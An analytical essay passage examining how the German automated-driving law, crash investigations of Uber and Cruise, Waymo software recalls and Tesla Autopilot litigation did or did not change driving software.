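The bill reached parliament in March 2021. In the explanatory notes to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government wrote that its clause on accidents was there to take account of the commission's findings on dilemmas, and it cited rule 7 by number. The Act came into force that July. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, a driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

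- (a) Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- (c) If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The notes repeat the commission's examples of such characteristics, but the statute omits the ban on offsetting victims. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find the Act less detailed than the commission's code. They point out that it does not define a personal characteristic and ask whether breaking a traffic rule might count as one. On offsetting victims, they think it plausible that the Act follows the constitutional court, but want lawmakers to state this clearly rather than leave it to companies.

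The government had left out the detail on purpose, arguing in the notes that any list of specific dilemmas would have gaps and that an abstract rule was therefore a better framework for programming. It also wrote that a rule on dilemmas had to respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The commission was therefore only one source of the clause, and perhaps not the main influence on its content.

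An ordinance of 24 June 2022, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), added more detailed requirements. One is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule", after Christoph von Hugo's remark about saving the one in the car. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not treat those other people as less important. This rule is the most direct effect of the 2016 newspaper controversy on the law. However, it forbids something Daimler had already said it would not do, and it doesn't require the car to sacrifice its occupants.

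The European Union adopted similar language in August 2022 in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics and placing the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside. It likewise has no explicit rule about saving the greater number of people.

### When a car may swerve

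UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, addresses the same emergencies in terms of the manoeuvre rather than the victims. At Level 3, the system drives in certain situations and the driver is expected to take over when the system reaches its limits (Bundestag research service, 2026). The German Act covers Level 4, where the car can bring itself to a safe state. Hölzer argues that this difference hardly matters in the last moments before a crash, because a request to take over would come too late.

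By his account, the regulation lets a car swerve instead of braking only under three conditions:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
2. The car will not hit another vehicle or road user in its predicted path.
3. It will not force a vehicle in the lane it enters to brake harder than that vehicle can manage.

Under the second condition, a car in a trolley dilemma may not swerve to save five people if doing so would hit a sixth, whoever that person is. The car therefore does not need to count or classify people, but it does have to predict where everyone will be.

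No one has established a link between this rule and the ethics debate. Hölzer points out that the rule closely resembles the scenarios philosophers discuss, but that is weak evidence, because Mobileye's engineers had drawn much the same principle from the law of negligence. An ordinary concern with safety would also be enough to explain the rule.

### What engineers had to do differently

The ban on personal characteristics may forbid something that no car does. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. He knows the field from working on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. The company has an interest in the answer, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and not on its behalf. But the commission made a similar admission about the technology in 2017, and I see no reason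 to doubt him on this point.

More importantly, he observes that a car can treat people unequally even if nobody has ranked them. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. If the training data contain too few people of a certain kind, the software may recognise them less reliably. To correct this, developers have to label different kinds of people in the data and test detection separately, for example by skin tone or body size. Condition (c) appears to require none of this work, because it covers the weight a system gives to personal characteristics, not how well it detects people. A car could therefore comply with the ban and still hit children more often than adults.

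Condition (b) does concern things that cars can detect, but it is hard to program. Suppose a planner must choose between a path on which the car will certainly scrape a parked vehicle and one on which it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist. If human life comes first without exception, the car must scrape the parked vehicle. If the planner multiplies severity by probability, it will choose the second path unless a death counts for more than a million scrapes. The statute doesn't specify how many scrapes a death counts for. It isn't even clear that condition (b) applies here, because the car will almost certainly harm nothing on the second path, so the harm is hardly "unavoidable".

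Hölzer reports that Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025), in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans*, see a tension between German and European law and the way software chooses a trajectory. Testing such software would require "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior", which Hölzer says nobody has yet found. He would have cars brake by default until they can adequately predict the consequences of swerving. Andrew Chatham said something similar about Google's cars in 2016.

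Manufacturers must produce evidence before they can sell a driverless car for use in Germany. The federal government's bill required them to assess the risks, prove that the vehicle was secure against attack and had a safe radio link, and formally declare that it met all the technical conditions. An approval shows that a manufacturer vouched for its accident-avoidance system, but not that anyone altered the planner, because a planner that never contained a ranking of people already satisfies condition (c). The government estimated manufacturers' compliance costs at about €300,000 a year in total and identified no one-off cost, although it could not quantify every duty. That estimate would be surprisingly low if the government had expected manufacturers to redesign their software.

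Other parts of the bill required more engineering work. For example, if a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, propose a manoeuvre and send data to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This requires new software and a remote control centre. The government's stated reason for the supervisor was compatibility with international road traffic rules, not the trolley debate.

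Companies are still lobbying over such provisions. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks lawmakers in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to let a company, not only a natural person, act as the supervisor. It also wants simpler procedures for adding neighbouring streets to an approved operating area.

### Applying the four tests

The timing and the documents provide unusually good evidence linking the debate to the statute. The minister appointed the commission just as the debate took off, two months after the commission reported the government promised a law, and the bill cites the commission as a source. How much the debate added to existing German law is less clear. Daimler had publicly cited German law against such choices eight months before rule 9 appeared. If that position guided its engineers, rule 9 did not require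 them to change their work.

The clause is only moderately specific. Many people in the debate wanted to know whom a car should hit, but the Act mostly rules out certain reasons for the choice. It leaves open whether to save one person or five, which was the original trolley problem.

California is a rough comparison, because companies were testing driverless cars there without any legal rule on dilemmas. The company reports that Martinho and colleagues searched are selective, but contain no sign that these companies were doing what the German law forbids.

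A new requirement for cars in public use counts as an engineering change, and the debate deserves part of the credit, as does the constitutional court. However, the requirement led to no documented change in any car's planning software. The ban could matter more later if sensors become able to distinguish a child from a pensioner and a manufacturer is tempted to use that information.

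## Crash investigations and recalls: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and within nine months the company had rewritten parts of its driving software. Germany's law, by contrast, led to no documented change in a planner. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the seconds before the crash in detail and lists what Uber changed afterwards. Few public records link an event to engineering changes more clearly.

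### The Tempe crash

The 49-year-old victim was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Its operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

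| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
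| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The software also assigned likely goals to objects, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

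When the software finally predicted a collision, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". It did this when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and expected the operator to handle real emergencies, but she got no warning when the second began. After that second, the car would brake if permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, without braking harder to reduce the impact.

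Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision, and an earlier prediction would have helped far more. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because the braking would have built up so slowly. If braking could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

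The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had set them to switch off in automated mode. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

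Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried a second employee, who logged unusual events. Uber then gave the operator a tablet for this task and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The operator in Tempe was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A rule for trolley dilemmas would not have helped, because the software did not recognise that a person was in the road.

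### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed it on 20 December 2018. NTSB records these changes:

| Area | At the time of the crash | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | |
| Jaywalking | Not a possible goal | A possible goal |
| Tracking history | Lost when the category changed | Kept |
| Emergency braking | Withheld for one second | No delay |
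| Unavoidable crash | Alert and gentle slowing | Maximum permitted braking |
| Limit on build-up of braking | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's safety systems | Off in automated mode | On, with new radar frequencies and a rule for conflicting brake commands |
| **Staffing** | | |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Supervision | Cameras whose recordings managers rarely checked | Camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away and alerts a supervisor |
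| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with breaks | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Training | At least three weeks | New course of at least three weeks, with annual recertification |
| Drug tests | Sporadic | Regular, before hiring and at random |
| Fatigue | One memo to supervisors | Formal policy and training |
| Written rules | One booklet | Separate policies that each employee acknowledges |
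| **Safety management** | | |
| Responsibility | Head of operations | Separate safety department with an experienced head |
| Safety and training teams | Part of operations | Independent of development and testing |
| Raising concerns | Operators encouraged to report violations | Any employee can ask for testing to stop |
| Safety plan | No formal plan | Plan published and sent to the federal regulator |
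| Safety management system | None | Begun, with four to five years to completion |
| **Road tests** | Up to 45 mph, in five locations | Up to 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

The software changes correct specific weaknesses that the crash exposed. NTSB's final report came out eleven months after testing resumed, so it did not cause the changes. During the inquiry, investigators had told Uber about safety problems, and the company had conducted its own review and commissioned an outside one. NTSB attributes the technical changes partly to the system's continuing development. Its only formal recommendation to Uber was to finish the safety management system that the company had already begun.

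Uber might eventually have made the same fixes through ordinary testing, but it had already had a good chance to do so. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers. The operators had trained with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but Uber had not prepared its software to handle jaywalkers.

The drawbacks of the new braking rule are less clear. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The company never used the system in a commercial driverless service of its own. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, after Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and agreed in December 2020 to sell the whole division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles.

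### A federal duty to report crashes

The NTSB can recommend safety changes but cannot require them. In December 2019, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make companies testing automated vehicles on public roads submit safety assessments, and to evaluate those assessments (NTSB, 2019). It also urged Arizona to have experts review applications for testing before approving them.

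NHTSA's main step was its Standing General Order of June 2021, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver assistance systems if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed somebody or involved a pedestrian, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA has amended the Order several times, and since June 2025 companies have had five days to make the first report.

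The Order does not require anyone to change a car, but it helps the regulator decide what to investigate. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the company told it about the crash that day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received the report, and NTSB opened one too. Companies had already described this danger in the reports that Martinho and colleagues read.

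### Why the Cruise car pulled over

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her underneath it for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a part of the software, the collision detection subsystem, chose what to do after an impact. Depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, the car would either stay still or pull over out of traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used two outside reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct how the choice went wrong:

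1. The car tracked the pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds. Its own body partly hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance.
2. The subsystem therefore mistook the impact for a side collision.
3. For that kind of collision, it chose to pull over. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.
4. A wheel began to spin because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a fault and brought the car to a stop. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

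Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driverless software that contained the subsystem. It wrote that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to the road. This was an engineering change to a deployed system if the test cars were using public roads.

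The recall report, however, describes a change only to the subsystem that acted after the impact. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points to mistakes the car made before the impact. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. It then predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for one. When she landed in its lane, it could still have avoided her by braking immediately.

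### What Cruise left out

Cruise met its regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the company did not disclose the dragging. Koopman reports that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Yet Cruise left it out of its one-day report under the Standing General Order and its ten-day update.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October despite the omission. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists the 2 October crash as one of two reported pedestrian crashes that led to the inquiry. The agency had also seen two public accounts of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But a regulator relying only on Cruise's first two reports would have had no reason to ask why the car moved after stopping.

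The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly, Cruise acknowledges, because it had not disclosed the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet. In its recall report, Cruise gives several reasons for the pause, including the DMV's decision, a wish to improve public trust, and an estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise filed the recall on 2 November, along with a crash report in which it finally mentioned the dragging.

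The suspension therefore helps explain the product decision to stop the cars, and perhaps the timing of the recall, but the content of the update came from analysing the crash. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, eventually shut the service down. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and Cruise then cut its workforce by 24%. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was on public roads.

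### How a software recall works

One of several recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how the procedure works. On 11 December 2023, Waymo cars in Phoenix twice hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup was facing the wrong way. In a statement quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says it informed NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 15 December, began updating its cars on 20 December and spoke to the regulator four more times before filing a "voluntary" recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* covers the software that the December update replaced. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the update by 12 January 2024, a month before the recall.

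A recall usually involves these steps:

1. The company decides that its product has a safety defect. At Waymo, an internal Safety Board decides, often after a separate committee has already restricted the cars or approved a fix.
2. The company files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, the risk, the events that revealed it, the number of vehicles and the remedy.
3. NHTSA gives the recall a number, publishes the report and can demand corrections.
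4. The company applies the remedy and tells the owners. Waymo and Cruise own their cars, unlike Tesla, which sells them, so they have no customers to write to and can simply send the cars new software.

Some of the defects help explain how the software makes decisions. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole while pulling over in an alley. According to The Robot Report, the software had assigned the pole a low "damage score" and the car's map lacked the hard edge of the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers the software and map versions in use before the company corrected these errors. The score resembles the severity column in the Google patent that Goodall discusses. Engineers changed a value of this kind in a deployed car because the car had hit a pole, and they did not need a public debate to do so.

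The school bus recall involved two conflicting rules. Waymo's cars had to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, but also had to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After a car stopped, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The company found the first known case through its own monitoring. It also learned of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The recall update made the cars prioritise staying still.

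After one of its cars failed to stop for floodwater in April 2026, Waymo began by restricting where and in what weather its cars could drive, rather than with new software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA demanded an amended report describing that remedy. Restricting service is a product decision, but Waymo also changed the cars' maps, which arguably makes the response an engineering change too.

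### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most persistent problem has been closed freeway lanes. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures, but on 18 May seven cars entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. In June the company installed an update that recognised construction zones better and slowed the cars when they might be in one. It resumed freeway trips that month.

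The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Days later it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already fixed the hand-signal problem with new software, but at the end of November it still had no final remedy for closed lanes.

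The table compares eight Waymo recalls from 2024 to 2026. The one filed in May 2025 concerned collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software released before 7 November 2024, so Waymo had released the fix six months before it filed the recall.

| Recall report | Vehicles | Trigger | Defect | Fix | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
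| February 2024 | 444 | Collisions with a towed pickup, 11 December 2023 | Wrong prediction of its movement | Software | 9 days to first update; about two months to recall |
| June 2024 | 672 | Collision with a pole, 21 May 2024 | Low damage score; road edge missing from map | Software and map | 8 days to software, 14 to map, 20 to recall |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates and chains | Failure to avoid such barriers | Software | Recall six months after the fix |
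| December 2025 | 3,067 | Car passed a stopped school bus, 22 September 2025 | Car moved off to avoid blocking the bus | Software | 44 days to first update; 79 to recall |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Car met a flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Car slowed but did not stop | Limits on service and map changes; final fix pending in May | Limits imposed the same day; report 16 days later |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones, from 11 April 2026 | Zones not recognised, or other hazards given priority | Software, after temporary limits | 62 days to recall; 66 to first update |
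| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 closed-lane incidents, from 1 October 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Freeway trips stopped; final fix pending on 30 November | Up to seven weeks to recall |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Poor response to manual traffic control | Software | Fix preceded recall |

In five of the eight cases, Waymo had installed the fix or was already installing it when it filed the recall, so the recall itself can hardly have caused those changes. Recalls do leave a record of engineering changes, which the ethics debates mostly did not. The possibility of regulatory action may still have made Waymo work faster, but the dates are not enough to determine by how much.

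The June freeway update clearly did not solve the problem, though it may have prevented some incidents. The fleet had grown by the autumn and nobody has published a rate per mile, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### How much credit the investigations deserve

Investigations are slow to address dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A correction reaches every car in a fleet, an advantage over teaching human drivers one at a time, but it may not reach other companies. In 2019, the NTSB reported that Uber's software had failed to remember a pedestrian's earlier positions. Four years later, Cruise's car lost track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. The two failures had different technical causes, so copying Uber's fix would not necessarily have helped Cruise. Still, a good test based on the Tempe crash would have checked what a car does when a person it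 was tracking seems to vanish.

It is also hard to say what ordinary testing would have found. Waymo's own monitoring caught the school bus defect without a crash, so internal work deserves most of the credit for finding it. It is less clear whether testing would have caught the fault behind the utility pole crash. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on the safety of automated vehicles, notes that the car was pulling over at the time and speculates that it could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, more testing of normal driving would have missed the fault.

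The Cruise defect was rarer still. By the company's estimate, a fleet driving a million miles a month would expect a dangerous recurrence once every ten months to about eight years. Simulation could have found the defect sooner, but only if somebody had thought of the scenario. According to Koopman, staff described tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Without the crash, the fix would probably have come years later.

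Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists five state and federal bodies that were investigating Cruise, including the Department of Justice and the securities regulator. It is impossible to measure how much each one influenced the company's decision to stop its cars. The engineering change is easier to explain, because Cruise did not need any of them to tell it that a car should stay still with a person underneath it. Waymo introduced its flood restrictions on the same day as its own incident, which suggests that a company can act before outside pressure builds, though it knows that regulators may ask questions later.

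The NTSB is independent, but companies write their own recall reports and decide how to describe a defect. The outside reports on Cruise do not cover safety engineering practices, and the technical one is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible. The two reports are therefore stronger evidence of the failures they document than of whether the remedies were adequate.

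Public criticism may have contributed to the Cruise crash. Before October 2023, the company's stranded cars had drawn angry publicity for blocking traffic and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this could have encouraged engineers to make the cars clear the road quickly after a collision, though he has no design document to prove it. If he is right, public pressure influenced deployed driving software and led the car to move when it should have waited for help.

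## Liability for driving software: Tesla and Mercedes-Benz

Investigators can explain a crash and regulators can press for a recall, but victims have to sue or settle to be compensated. A company that expects to pay them has a financial reason to make its software safer, and also to blame the driver. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz make a useful comparison because they divided the work of driving differently. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed at Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked at Level 3, so drivers could watch a film until the car signaled them to take over.

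### What a victim has to prove

Product liability is the body of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. The rules vary between American states, and the most important Tesla case arose in Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a victim there can establish a design defect in either of two ways:

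- The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody used it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product was not reasonably safe.

Foreseeable misuse therefore counts against the manufacturer, although it does not have to build the safest product possible.

Failure to warn is a separate claim. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of obvious dangers. A buyer who never read an inadequate warning usually cannot blame it for the injury, unless the warning's defect kept the buyer from reading it. A clear and accurate warning can defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but it does not automatically excuse a bad design.

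The defect must also have been a substantial cause of the injury, but it need not have been the only or main cause. The jury divides the fault among those responsible. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from the manufacturer, whereas a bystander hurt in the same crash could. The same defect can therefore cost Tesla millions or nothing, depending on who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

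Juries can add punitive damages, which punish bad conduct instead of compensating for a loss. They matter to design because a company can budget for ordinary claims more easily than for a punishment whose size it cannot predict.

### How Autopilot checked for attention

For years Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention by measuring the small turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. Owners found that an orange or a water bottle wedged in the wheel could produce the same force, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. If a driver ignored the audible warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive.

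Tesla's owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn on Autopilot on two-lane county roads and only capped the speed there at 45 mph. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, but Tesla did not respond.

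NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten in 19 of those. The drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks before crashing. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system drivers could use almost anywhere.

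NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. These figures are good evidence that the attention checks failed to keep drivers attentive, but they do not establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA began a series of meetings with Tesla about these findings on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five remedies:

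| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancelled the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | An optional setting that cancels both together |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls on those roads |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
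| Alerts were not prominent enough | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Most of the recall remedy was a real engineering change. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, almost 99%, as remedied. But Tesla did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

NHTSA doubted that the remedy was adequate and opened a new inquiry in April 2024. It had already counted 20 crashes involving updated cars, nine of them frontal. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The setting that cancels steering and cruise control together was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation.

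Twenty crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether it reduced the problem would require comparing crashes per mile before and after the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion to the inquiry.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla home on a county road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph cap, and the car was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was killed and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

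The software had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet, a pedestrian and the end of the road, but it did not sound an alert or brake. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which at that speed is about 11 seconds. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 strikeouts, including one on that trip, and had often cleared them by shifting into park and back.

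The plaintiffs said the car should have had three features it lacked: a block on using Autopilot on such roads, a camera that checked whether the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go to a jury. She did not treat McGee's carelessness as decisive, partly because he had expected Autopilot to prevent a collision. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual they had to read on the touchscreen, as Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

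Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But one of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought the 2023 remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because Tesla would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot by then. If she was right, Tesla could have prevented the death by making this fairly simple software change four years earlier.

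In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. McGee had settled separately. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending.

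Business groups have backed Tesla on appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing the company when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that Florida judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product, and that the three missing technologies were not standard in 2019. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Uber had suppressed emergency braking in its test cars because of a similar worry.

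The point about braking is reasonable. The argument from industry custom is less convincing for the other two technologies, because the NTSB had recommended both limits on where such systems work and better driver monitoring well before Tesla built McGee's car.

### The name Autopilot

California's DMV, which also licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over its marketing language, and Tesla later stopped using the term "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that the name "Autopilot" was also misleading. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as placing the name in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

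The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name or lose its dealer licence for a month. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirms that Tesla complied, and no suspension took effect.

This was regulation of advertising, not liability for a crash, and its documented result was a change in wording. A better name might still make people drive more carefully. NHTSA thought "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and in a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers believed the car could drive itself. But Cummings acknowledged in the Florida case that she had no empirical data that the name confused users.

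The table sorts Tesla's responses by type to show which pressures led to software changes. It includes a lawsuit over the death of a driver named Huang, which Tesla settled just before trial, and an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that moves a car with nobody at the wheel. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that NHTSA accepted six software updates as an adequate fix and did not require a recall.

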